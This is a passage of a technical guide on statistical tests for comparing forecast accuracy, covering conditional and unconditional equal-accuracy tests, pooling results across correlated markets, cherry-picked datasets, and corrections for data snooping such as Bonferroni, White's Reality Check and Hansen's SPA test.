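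Giacomini and White's null hypothesis concerns the forecasts as issued, including their estimation error. The conditional form requires the expected loss difference to be zero on every date given everything known at the time, so nobody could predict which forecast will do better next. The unconditional form requires only that the two methods be equally accurate on average. The theory assumes a training window of limited length, which excludes expanding windows. With a limited window, the estimates keep fluctuating however long the test period is, so forecasts from nested models do not converge to each other and the normal approximation can work.

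Under this approach, a simple wrong model can beat a correct one with many coefficients. In the example with a 0.5% signal and 1,000 training days, the zero forecast is better, even though the regression contains the true model.

#### Can the conditional null hypothesis ever be true?

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, showed how restrictive the conditional version is. The loss difference can also be written as

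d = (f − b)(2r − b − f)

Both forecasts are known in advance, so the expected value of d given past data is (f − b)(2m − b − f), where m is the conditional mean. If the forecasts differ, this is zero only when m = (b + f)/2. The conditional null hypothesis therefore requires m to be exactly halfway between the two forecasts, estimation errors included, on every day they differ. With a benchmark of zero, m would have to equal half the model's forecast. In the running example m is always zero, so the conditional null hypothesis is false on every day with a nonzero forecast.

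McCracken (2020) uses inflation forecasts from three banks to illustrate the problem. If Morgan Stanley's forecasts were conditionally as accurate as both J.P. Morgan's and Goldman Sachs's, then J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would have to issue identical forecasts. McCracken constructed artificial data for which the null hypothesis holds, but the series had to depend on its own past over exactly the window that the forecaster used.

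The null hypothesis is almost never exactly true, but in most of McCracken's simulations the test did not reliably detect departures from it. With up to 175 forecasts, the test often rejected a false null hypothesis only slightly more frequently than a true one. A researcher should therefore not read an insignificant result as evidence that two methods are equally good.

#### Equal accuracy on average

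The unconditional null hypothesis is more realistic. For example, zero and the average of the last T returns are equally accurate when T = (σ/μ)², the break-even point calculated earlier. But Giacomini and White's simplest statistic ignores autocorrelation, which is valid under the conditional null hypothesis but not when the methods are equal only on average, because successive rolling windows share most of their data. McCracken (2019) points out in an earlier version of the paper that the loss differences can then be correlated at lags almost as long as the window. With a 1,000-day window, a 250-day test period is too short to estimate those correlations.

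Zhu and Timmermann suggest a t-test on block averages, like the five-block test described earlier. In one simulation with highly skewed data, 200 forecasts and ten-day windows, the test reduced the false rejection rate from 17% to 5%. But they used only two blocks, so a two-sided 5% test required a t-statistic of 12.7, which a model with a small advantage would rarely reach.

With a fixed window, the normal approximation fails altogether. Suppose returns have a true mean of 0.1σ and the researcher estimates it once, from 100 days. This estimate is exactly as accurate as a forecast of zero when averaged over all possible training samples, but the researcher has only one sample. If the estimate is 0.15σ, it beats zero by an average of 0.0075σ² a day, and if it is 0.25σ, it loses by 0.0125σ². Over a long enough test period, the comparison will almost certainly favor one forecast, even though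 the method and the benchmark are equally accurate on average.

McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, used this kind of example to refute claims by Giacomini and White and by Diebold that the statistic would be approximately normal. Diebold required only that the loss difference have a stable mean, variance and autocorrelation, but in the example the autocorrelation never fades. The ordinary test still makes sense with a fixed window if the researcher wants to evaluate the coefficients actually in use. It cannot show how well the same procedure would do with another training sample.

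### Overlapping models and unknown estimation methods

Convergence can also affect comparisons between two configurations when neither contains the other. Suppose one regression uses trading volume, the other uses an interest rate, and both include yesterday's return. If only yesterday's return has any predictive value, both forecasts approach the same regression as the training data grow. Corradi and colleagues call such models overlapping. Their solution is to add a small amount of artificial noise to the Diebold–Mariano statistic:

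[√n·d̄ + η·(1/√n) Σuₜ] / √[V + η²·(1/n) Σuₜ²]

Here d̄ is the average loss difference, V is its estimated long-run variance, each uₜ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and η shrinks as the sample grows. If the forecasts differ, V stays well above zero and the noise has almost no effect. If they converge, V approaches zero and the noise dominates, but the ratio still has an approximately normal distribution. The researcher can therefore use ordinary critical values without first testing whether the models overlap.

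In the simulations, this test rejected a true null hypothesis at close to the intended rate, whereas the ordinary test rejected too rarely with overlapping models and too often with clearly different ones. However, two researchers with the same data can get slightly different p-values because the test uses random numbers. The formula for choosing η also requires derivatives of the function minimised to fit the model, which are not available for a random forest.

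Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, propose a test for evaluators who don't know how the forecasts were made. West's correction requires knowing the model, the estimation method and the length of the training sample, which commercial forecasters seldom disclose. Demetrescu and colleagues average the loss difference over short moving windows rather than the whole test period, and base the test on the largest average in absolute value. Their rule of thumb gives ten-day windows for a 250-day test period. Estimation error matters little within a window so much shorter than the training sample, and the critical values account for picking the largest of many averages.

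The advantage is clearest for models fitted by methods other than least squares. In simulations of lasso and ridge forecasts with an initial training sample of 500 and a test period of 200 or 300, the ordinary test rejected a true null hypothesis 14% to 16% of the time at the 5% level, compared with 6% to 7% for the new test. The new test was less reliable when the training sample was much shorter than the test period.

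The null hypothesis is equal accuracy on every date, so the test can reject it because the model was better for two weeks, even if it was no better over the year. In one application, professional economic forecasters outperformed simple statistical methods mainly during recessions. The test is less suited to comparing a model with a special case of itself, because the statistic divides by the long-run standard deviation of the loss difference, which is zero at the population coefficients if the extra features are useless.

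### Choosing a test

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the features add any signal to the benchmark? | Clark–West, or an F-test on the full sample for a regression chosen in advance | The fitted forecast may still be worse than the benchmark |
| Is this series of forecasts more accurate than the benchmark? | Diebold–Mariano, without the adjustment | With a fixed window, the result applies only to the coefficients in use |
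| Is this method, with its rolling window, more accurate on average? | Giacomini–White, unconditional version, with a correction for autocorrelation | The test period should be much longer than the training window |
| Can anyone predict which forecast will do better next? | Giacomini–White, conditional version | The null hypothesis is almost never exactly true, and the test often misses this |
| Are two models with partly different features equally accurate at their population coefficients? | Corradi and colleagues | Depends on random draws; needs a suitable parametric model |
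| Did forecasts from unknown methods differ in accuracy at any time? | Demetrescu and colleagues | A brief difference can be enough for rejection |

For the table of 240 cells, the Diebold–Mariano test is relevant to the claim that a configuration forecasts better than a forecast of zero, and the Clark–West test is relevant to the weaker claim that its features contain information about future returns. The neural network on feature set F passes both tests in Market 4, although both claims are false. Neither test accounts for the search.

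## Combining results from several markets

The Diebold–Mariano and Clark–West tests each compare two forecasts of a single series. With five markets, a researcher also has to decide how to weight each market and judge how much independent evidence the five provide together.

### A calm market and a volatile one

Two invented markets, separate from the running example, show why the weights matter. One is calm and the other is volatile, with ten times the variance in returns. The benchmark is a forecast of zero.

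| | Benchmark's MSE | Model P's MSE | Model Q's MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Volatile market | 10.00 | 10.10 | 9.95 |
| Both, pooled | 5.50 | 5.54 | 5.485 |

The pooled MSE averages the squared errors over all days in both markets. Q has a lower pooled MSE than both the benchmark and P. In the volatile market, Q reduces the benchmark's MSE of 10 by 0.5%, or 0.05, which is more than the 2%, or 0.02, that it adds to the benchmark's MSE of 1 in the calm market.

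The volatile market also causes nearly all the noise. If forecasts grow in proportion to volatility, the standard deviation of the loss difference is ten times as large in the volatile market as in the calm one. If the markets are also independent, the volatile market accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance of the pooled loss difference, so adding the calm market to the study hardly changes the result.

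### What each summary hides

There are several ways to put the markets on a common scale, and they disagree about P and Q.

| Summary | Model P | Model Q | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative MSE in each market | 0.98 and 1.01 | 1.02 and 0.995 | The size of the errors in the original units; a weak benchmark in one market |
| Pooled R² | −0.73% | +0.27% | Results in calm markets |
| Average of the market R² values | +0.50% | −0.75% | Whether one market produced the whole result |
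| Geometric mean of the relative MSEs | 0.995 | 1.007 | The same |
| Average rank of the two models | 1.5 | 1.5 | The size of every gain and loss |
| Markets won against the benchmark | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | The size of every gain and loss |

Pooled R² is one minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the benchmark's across all markets. It equals the average of the market R² values, weighted by the benchmark's total squared error in each market, so the weights here are 1/11 and 10/11. A positive pooled R² can therefore hide a negative R² in an important group. Gu and colleagues use pooled R² for individual stocks. Partial least squares, a method that compresses their 920 predictors into a few combinations, had a pooled R² of 0.27% over all stocks and 0.42% among the 1,000 smallest, but −0.14% among the 1,000 largest, where most of the money is invested.

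A simple average of R² values gives every market the same weight, but one very low value can dominate it, because R² cannot exceed 100% and has no lower limit. Hollstein, Prokopczuk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the equity premium around the globe*, forecast monthly stock-market returns in 81 countries. With inflation as the predictor, the average out-of-sample R² in developed markets was −12.87%, while every other single predictor averaged between −1.1% and +0.7%. A few countries with extreme forecasts could produce the inflation average, so it helps to report the median as well.

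The average of the countries' R² values and the R² from pooled errors can differ in sign. With stock-market volatility as the predictor, Hollstein and colleagues found an average R² of −1.00% across developed countries. When they instead estimated one common slope for all these countries and pooled the errors, the R² was +2.08%, though not significantly positive. They changed both the estimation and the scoring, so the difference cannot be attributed to pooling the errors alone.

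The arithmetic mean of MSE ratios depends on which forecast is the denominator, a problem the geometric mean avoids. Suppose forecast A has half of B's MSE in one market and twice B's in another. The ratios of A's MSE to B's are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. The ratios of B's MSE to A's are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so B looks 25% worse than A. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. For daily returns, where relative MSEs are close to one, taking the geometric mean is almost the same as averaging the R² values.

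The right weights depend on the purpose. An investor who holds the same dollar amount in each market has reason to care more about errors in the volatile one. A researcher who claims that a method works in general should weight the markets equally and also publish the individual ratios. Both need to fix the weights before seeing the scores, because the choice of weights can determine whether P or Q comes first.

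### How much evidence correlated markets contain

Suppose the loss differences in m markets have equal variances and a correlation of ρ between each pair. Their average then has the same variance as an average over

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent markets. For five markets with a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. The last column below gives the standard error of a configuration's average R² over the five markets of the running example.

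| Correlation | Five markets are worth | Twenty markets are worth | Standard error, five markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 0.57% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.76% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.05% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.22% |

However many markets the researcher adds, the number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, that limit is 1.7.

A high correlation between returns does not by itself imply a high correlation between loss differences. With a benchmark of zero, most of the variation in the loss difference comes from the product of the return and the forecast. If returns are unpredictable, the correlation between two markets' products is approximately

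(correlation of the returns) × (correlation of the forecasts)

In the running example, the forecasts for different markets are independent, so the loss differences are uncorrelated even if all five markets crash together. Real models usually make similar forecasts for similar markets, because they share inputs such as interest rates or respond to the same recent price movements. Returns correlated at 0.8 and forecasts correlated at 0.75 would produce the correlation of 0.6 in the table.

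### Testing the average gain

A test of the average gain must allow for this correlation, and the simplest way is to turn the five series into one. The researcher divides each market's daily loss difference by the benchmark's MSE in that market, then averages across markets on each date:

d̄ₜ = (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢₜ / Bᵢ

Here dᵢₜ is the loss difference in market i on date t, and Bᵢ is the benchmark's MSE in that market. The researcher then applies the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test to the 250 daily averages. If all markets have the same test dates, the mean of this series equals the average of the market R² values. A crash that hits all five markets correctly counts as one observation. The researcher does not need to estimate the correlations between markets, because the variance of the daily averages already reflects them.

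For feature set C with gradient boosting, the average R² is +0.32%. If the markets are independent, the test statistic is 0.32/0.57 = 0.56. If their loss differences have a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.32/1.05 = 0.30. The result isn't significant in either case, but the correlation could change the conclusion for a statistic nearer the threshold. When two forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation is 0.6, a one-sided 5% test that treats the 1,250 loss differences as independent will reject equal accuracy about 19% of the time.

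Gu and colleagues apply this method to stocks, except that they average the raw squared errors, so volatile stocks count for more. Their panel averages more than 6,000 stocks a month, and the test period has 360 months. The best neural network had more than twice the pooled R² of the regression on three company characteristics, but the test statistic for the difference was only 2.13. This is significant in an ordinary two-sided 5% test but not after their adjustment for 12 comparisons. The random forest's statistic against the same regression was 1.64, which is not significant even in the ordinary test. The effective sample size is much closer to the 360 months than to the two million returns.

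When markets are in different time zones, the variance estimate for the daily averages should include at least one lag. New York closes after Tokyo, so American news moves Tokyo's prices on the next date, which creates autocorrelation in those averages.

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, proved that the test allows any pattern of dependence between markets, as long as dependence over time is weak and there are many dates. They also simulated loss differences driven by shocks common to all series. At a nominal 5% level, a test that ignored the common shocks rejected a true null hypothesis 45% to 80% of the time, while the rejection rate of a version based on the averages for each date stayed close to 5%.

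The same version still rejected too often when forecast errors were strongly autocorrelated, about 25% of the time with 50 dates and 11% to 13% even with 1,000. A t-test on block averages was more reliable. It works like the five-block test described earlier, except that each block is averaged over all series.

Running a t-test on the five market averages as if they were independent would be a mistake. The test estimates the standard error from the spread between markets, but a shock that moves all of them together doesn't change that spread. With a correlation of 0.6, the true standard error is 2.9 times the estimated one, and a one-sided 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 25% of the time. Qu and colleagues correct for this by first transforming the market averages to remove their correlations. The correction brought the rejection rate close to 5% but can make real differences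 harder to detect.

### An average gain and a gain in every market

A positive average is compatible with losses in several markets. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, therefore distinguish three null hypotheses:

- **Overall.** The forecasts are equally accurate on average over all markets.
- **Clustered.** They are equally accurate on average within each of several groups chosen in advance, such as developed and emerging markets.
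- **Joint.** They are equally accurate in every market.

If a model gains 1% in half the markets and loses 1% in the other half, the overall hypothesis is true and the joint one is false. To test the joint hypothesis, the researcher collects the average loss differences of the m markets in a vector D and calculates

J = n·D′Ω⁻¹D

where n is the number of dates and Ω is the estimated long-run covariance matrix of the loss differences. In large samples J follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, so with five markets the 5% critical value is 11.07. When the markets are independent, J is simply the sum of the squared Diebold–Mariano statistics.

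In the running example, J is 1.8 for C with gradient boosting and 9.4 for F with the neural network. For H with lasso, which lost in all five markets, it is 9.7. Squaring removes the distinction between gains and losses, so even a significant J would show only that the forecasts differ somewhere. Ω also becomes difficult to estimate with many markets, because it contains 15 variances and covariances for five markets and 3,741 for 86.

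To claim a gain in every market, a researcher can run a one-sided test in each and require all of them to pass. This needs no correction for the number of tests. If the model has no real gain in at least one market, that market's test passes at most 5% of the time, so all the tests pass together at most 5% of the time. However, this method rarely detects real gains. The skilled forecaster from earlier, who passes in a single market about 20% of the time, would pass in all five independent markets about 0.03% of the time. The test of the average gain would detect the same skill about 55% of the time, but only 25% if the loss differences were correlated at 0.6, which is little better than testing a single market.

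Tests on groups fall between these extremes. Qu and colleagues compared forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with those of Consensus Economics, which surveys private forecasters. The IMF's forecasts of current-year inflation were significantly more accurate overall. This was mostly due to its results outside the advanced economies and its relatively accurate forecasts for advanced economies during the 2008 financial crisis.

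### Groups chosen after seeing the results

The clustered test assumes that the researcher defined the groups beforehand. A later paper, *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues, 2025), studies what happens when an algorithm forms the groups from the loss differences themselves. In simulations with two equally accurate forecasts, an ordinary test on these groups found a difference 82% to 100% of the time, because the algorithm had separated the series where one forecast did better by chance from those where it did worse.

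The researcher can avoid this by using early dates to form the groups and later dates to test them, provided the relative accuracy of the forecasts is stable. Akgün and colleagues also developed a test that uses all the dates and adjusts the p-value for how the algorithm chose the groups.

One study compared monthly forecasts for 86 currencies against the dollar from 2004 to 2023. To make the currencies comparable, it divided each return by the standard deviation of that currency's returns over the previous 60 months and capped the results at five standard deviations. A regression on the previous month's return was clearly more accurate on average than a forecast of no change, but a handful of currencies still determined the average. In the next table, positive numbers mean the regression was more accurate.

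| Currencies | Average loss difference |
|---|---|
| Nicaragua | 17.9 |
| Costa Rica, Rwanda | 2.2 |
| Ghana, Honduras, Sierra Leone | 1.0 |
| 12 others | 0.24 |
| 68, including the euro, yen and pound | −0.036 |

These figures imply an average of about 0.30 over all 86 currencies, of which Nicaragua alone contributes 0.21. Its currency depreciated steadily under government management, and the regression captured this trend while the no-change forecast did not. For the other 68, no change was slightly better, much as Meese and Rogoff would have expected. The evidence that the groups really differ depends partly on how the researchers estimated the covariances and how many groups they allowed, but the table alone shows that the average is a poor indication of the results for the euro or the yen.

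Dividing by past volatility did not prevent this and probably contributed to it, because a tightly managed currency has such a small standard deviation that even a modest trend looks large when divided by it.

### Why rank tests mislead when markets move together

Ranks avoid such outliers. The Friedman test is a common way to compare many models across many datasets. The researcher ranks k models within each of m markets and calculates each model's average rank, Rⱼ. If no model is better than the others, the average ranks should be similar, and the statistic

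[12m / (k(k + 1))] × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This approximation requires the rankings in different markets to be independent.

If the five markets were copies of one another, the six models on feature set A would have the same ranking in each. The statistic would be m(k − 1) = 25, far above the 5% critical value of 11.07. The test would therefore reject every time, even though the data came from only one market and even if no model had any skill.

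Partial dependence is enough to cause trouble. The statistic can also be written as

(k − 1) × (1 + (m − 1) × average correlation between the markets' rankings)

The test statistic averages 5 when the rankings are independent. With an average correlation of 0.6 it averages 17, so a typical result would look highly significant. Shocks that raise every model's error equally don't affect the statistic, because they leave the ranks unchanged. Chance inflates it when the same model does well in several markets at once, for example because that model forecast falling prices everywhere before a global crash.

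Adding markets from the same region makes the result of a rank test look more certain but adds little information. Averaging each model's losses over all markets and then ranking the models within separate blocks of time removes this error, though it leaves few rankings to test.

### Winning in most markets

Papers often support a small average gain by counting wins, as in "the model beats the benchmark in four of the five markets". In the running example, a useless configuration has a positive R² in any one market with probability p = 0.215. With independent markets, the chance of at least four wins in five is

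5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.0089

or just under 1%. But with 48 configurations, the chance that at least one of them does this is 1 − (1 − 0.0089)⁴⁸, about 35%. For three or more wins the chance is 7% for one configuration and 97% for at least one in 48, so the three wins of C with gradient boosting are no surprise.

A configuration is more likely to win in most or all markets when its scores are correlated across them. With a correlation of 0.6 across the five markets, it wins in four or more about 10% of the time instead of 1%, and at least one of 48 independent configurations almost certainly does. Correlation also affects a sign test, which treats each market as a coin toss. If a forecast is exactly as accurate as the benchmark, its probability of winning in all five markets is 1/32, or 3%, when the markets are independent and about 20% when the correlation is 0.6.

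A win count also leaves out the size of each result. A model with an R² of 0.1% in four markets and −3% in the fifth wins in four of five, although its average R² is −0.52%.

### Choosing which markets to report

The researcher may also choose the markets after seeing the scores. C with gradient boosting averages +0.32% over all five markets, but +0.83% over Markets 1, 3 and 4. For a useless configuration in independent markets, reporting only the best three of five raises the expected average from −1% to about −0.3%, even before any selection among configurations.

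In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (December 2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues measured how much freedom this choice gives. They scored 13 forecasting methods, from simple statistical rules to large neural networks, on what they count as 13 public datasets, covering subjects such as tourism, retail sales and road traffic. For each method, they looked for the small sets of datasets on which it ranked best.

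| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | — | 77% |

With four selected datasets, a typical number in the reviewed papers, six of the 13 methods could be presented as the best. Informer, a neural network for long forecasts, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but could appear best on as many as five selected datasets. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

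These percentages show what researchers could find by searching deliberately, not how often they select datasets this way. Roque and colleagues also used a percentage error rather than squared error, and their datasets differ more than stock markets do. With five stock indices, real differences between markets would probably affect the results less, but daily returns are so noisy that chance alone can reorder the models.

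*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) contains an earlier demonstration from classification, which assigns each series to a category. It presents a mock report on a new method that beat a standard one on all 20 datasets shown. The numbers were real, but the method was to delete the first quarter of every series. On the full archive of 85 datasets, it reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19, and its losses were generally larger than its gains. Dau and colleagues point out that an outsider can't tell whether a researcher chose a subset before or after seeing the results. Listing every market scored, with a reason fixed in advance for each exclusion, removes that doubt.

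### When another market is fresh evidence

When a configuration that won in one market also does well in another, the second result may add little evidence if both tests cover the same dates. Suppose the researcher picks the best of 48 useless configurations in Market 1, where its expected score is +1.8%. If its loss differences in Market 2 are independent of those in Market 1, its expected score there is −1%. But if they are correlated at 0.6 and the test dates are the same, 60% of its luck carries over, and its expected score in Market 2 is about +0.7%. Market 2 then appears to confirm the result, even though the researcher never used it in the search. A test on later dates would not share this luck, even in Market 1.

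Data from other countries are most useful for testing a pattern that someone else first found in different data. Hollstein and colleagues make this argument for their sample of 81 countries. Much of the earlier work on forecasting market returns used American data, so they tested whether its methods worked elsewhere, using data from 1871 to 2015. They argue that the less developed markets add many independent observations because their returns are only weakly correlated with those of developed markets.

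One of these methods averages the forecasts from separate regressions on up to 11 predictors. In developed markets, its average out-of-sample R² against the historical mean was 0.91%, and the Clark–West test was significant at the 10% level in 16 of the 23 countries (70%). If the forecasts were useless, we would expect about two to pass. Correlation between countries does not change this expected number, but it makes counts far above it more likely. Measuring every return in dollars probably adds to the correlation, since a rise in the dollar lowers all the other countries' returns at once.

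After 1990, the average R² in developed markets was only 0.10%, and the test was significant in three of 23 countries (13%). The post-1990 test also used training windows of ten years instead of twenty, which makes the estimates noisier. A version of the method that gave volatile months less weight in the regressions produced significant results in 61% of developed countries over the full period and 57% after 1990.

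A simpler signal is whether the index is above its average over the past 12 months. Its average R² in developed markets also fell, from +0.66% to −0.82%. A signal could therefore predict well across many countries over the full sample and still fail in later years.

Hollstein and colleagues also found that the average return of all developed markets in one month significantly improved the forecast for the next month in 57% of those markets. Country results linked in this way are not independent trials, even when each country has its own predictors.

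A failure in another market is not conclusive either, because a real pattern may depend on high trading costs or on news spreading slowly. Hollstein and colleagues found that returns were more predictable in emerging and frontier markets than in developed ones. A researcher who expects such a difference can name the markets where the configuration should work before scoring it there.

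## Testing the best of many configurations

The highest-scoring of the 240 cells, the neural network on feature set F in Market 4, has a one-sided Diebold–Mariano p-value of 0.02, calculated as if it were the only cell tested. A researcher who picked this cell because it scored highest in the table needs the probability that the best of 240 cells would score at least this well by chance.

### Bonferroni and Holm

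The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests. If a researcher runs K tests at a level of α/K each, the probability of at least one false positive is at most

K × α/K = α

because the probability that any of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false positive the familywise error rate.

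With 240 cells, a p-value must be below 0.05/240 = 0.0002 to be significant, which raises the one-sided threshold from 1.645 to 3.53 standard errors. One standard error is 1.27%, so the threshold is an out-of-sample R² of about 4.5%. The winning cell's R² of +2.6% is well below that, and its Clark–West statistic of 2.85 is also too low. But the skilled forecaster from earlier, with an expected R² of +1%, would pass only about 0.3% of the time, so one year of test data is far too little for a search of this size.

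Holm's method is less strict after the first rejection. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here are four invented p-values, tested at the 5% level.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
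| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |

One result is significant under Bonferroni and two are under Holm. Holm stops at the p-value of 0.030, so 0.040 also fails, even though it is below its own threshold. Holm never helps the best configuration, because the threshold for that configuration is the same as under Bonferroni.

Both methods are too strict when configurations are correlated, because they allow for the worst possible dependence between the tests, as Romano and Wolf (2005) explain in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*. If all K tests were copies of one another, a p-value of 0.05 would be enough, but Bonferroni would still require 0.05/K. The next table gives the correct 5% threshold for the best of 48 configurations in one market when every pair of scores has the same correlation. Bonferroni's threshold is 3.08 at every correlation.

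| Correlation | Correct threshold, in standard errors | R² needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.07 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.87 | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 2.28 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 1.645 | 2.1% |

The Bonferroni correction is almost exact for independent configurations. When the correlation between configurations is 0.9, it requires an R² of 3.9%, although 2.9% would be enough. In a real table, the correlations are uneven and unknown, and an estimate of the effective number of configurations can be badly wrong. It is therefore better to derive the threshold from the loss differences.

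### White's Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests the best of many configurations by resampling the test dates. The null hypothesis is that no configuration is more accurate than the benchmark in the long run, so the largest expected loss difference is zero or less. The test has five steps.

1. Arrange the loss differences in a matrix with one row for each date and one column for each configuration.
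2. Average each column, giving d̄ₖ for configuration k, and record the largest average.
3. Build an artificial test period of the same length by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement. Every date brings its whole row with it.
4. Average each column over the artificial period, subtract that column's actual average d̄ₖ, and record the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 between 500 and 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima that exceed the actual maximum.

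The blocks preserve autocorrelation, and in White's version their lengths are random. After each date, the researcher jumps to a new random date with probability q and otherwise continues with the next date, so the average block is 1/q days long. If the loss differences are independent over time, q can be 1. Stronger autocorrelation requires a smaller q.

Keeping each row together preserves the correlations between configurations. The results for ridge regression and lasso therefore rise and fall together in the artificial data, so including both raises the maximum little more than including one. White also describes a version that estimates all the covariances and simulates from them, but 240 cells have 28,920 distinct variances and covariances, and the running example has only 250 dates to estimate them from.

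Step 4, called recentring, subtracts the actual averages from the averages in the artificial periods. The artificial averages scatter around the actual ones, and the subtraction centres them on zero, where they would be centred if every configuration were exactly as good as the benchmark. Here is one artificial period for three invented configurations, in per cent of the benchmark's MSE.

| Configuration | Actual average | Artificial average | After recentring |
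|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Y | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Z | −0.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |

The recentred maximum of 1.4 exceeds the actual maximum of 0.8, so this artificial period counts towards the p-value. If 180 of 1,000 artificial periods counted, the p-value would be 0.18.

The cells in the running example are independent, so calculating the p-value doesn't require resampling. If all 240 cells are as accurate as the benchmark, the probability that at least one has a test statistic of at least 2.05 is 1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁴⁰, or about 0.99. For the Clark–West statistic of 2.85, the probability is about 0.41.

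The Reality Check resamples finished forecasts without refitting the models. Corradi and Swanson (2011), in *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions*, explain that this is acceptable under the conditions that make estimation error negligible in West's theory. Otherwise the resampling must also reproduce the error in the estimated coefficients.

### Thousands of models for one stock index

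White applied the test to forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns over 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994. White fitted a regression to every combination of three from 29 indicators that traders calculate from past prices, such as momentum and moving averages, which gave 3,654 models. The benchmark was a regression with only a constant. The naive p-values in the table are calculated as if the best model were the only one tried.

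| Criterion | Best model | Benchmark | Naive p-value | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.006373 | 0.006410 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Days with the direction right | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.004 | 0.204 |

The best model by squared error had an out-of-sample R² of about 1.2%, which would be impressive for daily returns if a researcher had chosen the model in advance. Neither this result nor the gain in directional accuracy is significant after correcting for the number of configurations tested. The directional result better illustrates why the correction matters, because its uncorrected p-value of 0.004 would convince most readers.

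The correction is still much milder than Bonferroni's, which would multiply the unrounded naive p-value for direction, 0.0036, by 3,654 and give a bound far above one. White tracked the p-value through the search and found that it dropped whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly, because the forecasts were highly correlated. Trying many similar models therefore raises the p-value less than their number suggests.

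Sullivan, Timmermann and White later tested 7,846 trading rules on the Dow Jones index, comparing returns instead of squared errors. The lecture slides *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* (2014) reproduce their results. The best rule earned 17.2% a year over the 100 years to 1996, with a corrected p-value of 0.000, so the test can detect a superior rule among thousands when the evidence is strong.

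From 1987 to 1996, the best rule earned 14.4% a year, with a naive p-value of 0.004 and a p-value of 0.341 after correcting for the search over many rules. The best rule in a smaller set from an earlier study earned only 8.6% a year over the same period, but the evidence for it was stronger, with a corrected p-value of 0.154.

### How poor configurations weaken the test

Configuration Z did 0.9% worse than the benchmark, yet it had the highest value in the artificial period above. Recentring treats every configuration as if it might be as good as the benchmark, so configurations with almost no chance of beating it still raise the threshold. Corradi and Swanson point out that adding irrelevant models therefore raises the p-value.

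Suppose one configuration has an expected test statistic of 2.5. Tested alone, it would exceed the threshold of 1.645 about 80% of the time. If the researcher adds 47 independent configurations that are far worse than the benchmark, the threshold rises to 3.07 and the original configuration passes about 28% of the time. Someone who wanted to show that nothing beats the benchmark could get that result by adding poor configurations.

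Erratic forecasts cause even more trouble, because the Reality Check compares raw averages. Suppose we add a cell to the 240 in the running example, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.4σ. Its expected R² is −16%, with a standard error of 5.3%. After recentring, its average exceeds 8.6% in one artificial period out of 20, so this one cell raises the threshold for all the others from about 4.5% to about 8.6%.

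Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (SPA), published in 2005, makes two changes. It divides each average by its own standard error, which statisticians call studentizing:

SPA statistic = max(0, largest value of √n·d̄ₖ/ωₖ)

where ωₖ² is the long-run variance of configuration k's loss difference. The erratic cell is then measured against its own noise, and adding it to the other 240 barely changes the threshold.

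The lecture slides reproduce Hansen's example of two independent forecasts. One is exactly as good as the benchmark and has a standard error of 2. The other is better than the benchmark by 2 and has a standard error of 1. Studentizing raises the probability of detecting the second forecast's advantage from about 15% to about 53%.

The other change concerns recentring. The SPA test subtracts a configuration's actual average only if its statistic is above

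−√(2 log log n)

which is −1.85 for 250 days. A configuration below this limit keeps its poor average in the artificial periods, so it seldom supplies the maximum. Those slightly behind the benchmark must still be recentred, since they may be equally good and have had bad luck. In the running example, about 35 of the 240 cells would fall below the limit, and the threshold would drop only from 3.52 to 3.48. The adjustment matters more when a program generates hundreds of models and many are terrible.

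Hansen also gives an upper p-value, computed by recentring every configuration, and a lower one, computed by recentring only those ahead of the benchmark. A wide gap between the two p-values is a sign that the list contains many poor configurations.

The SPA test is usually the better choice, but Corradi and Swanson note that nobody can prove that it is more powerful in every case. Hansen concedes that the unstudentized statistic can be more powerful when all the loss differences have the same variance.

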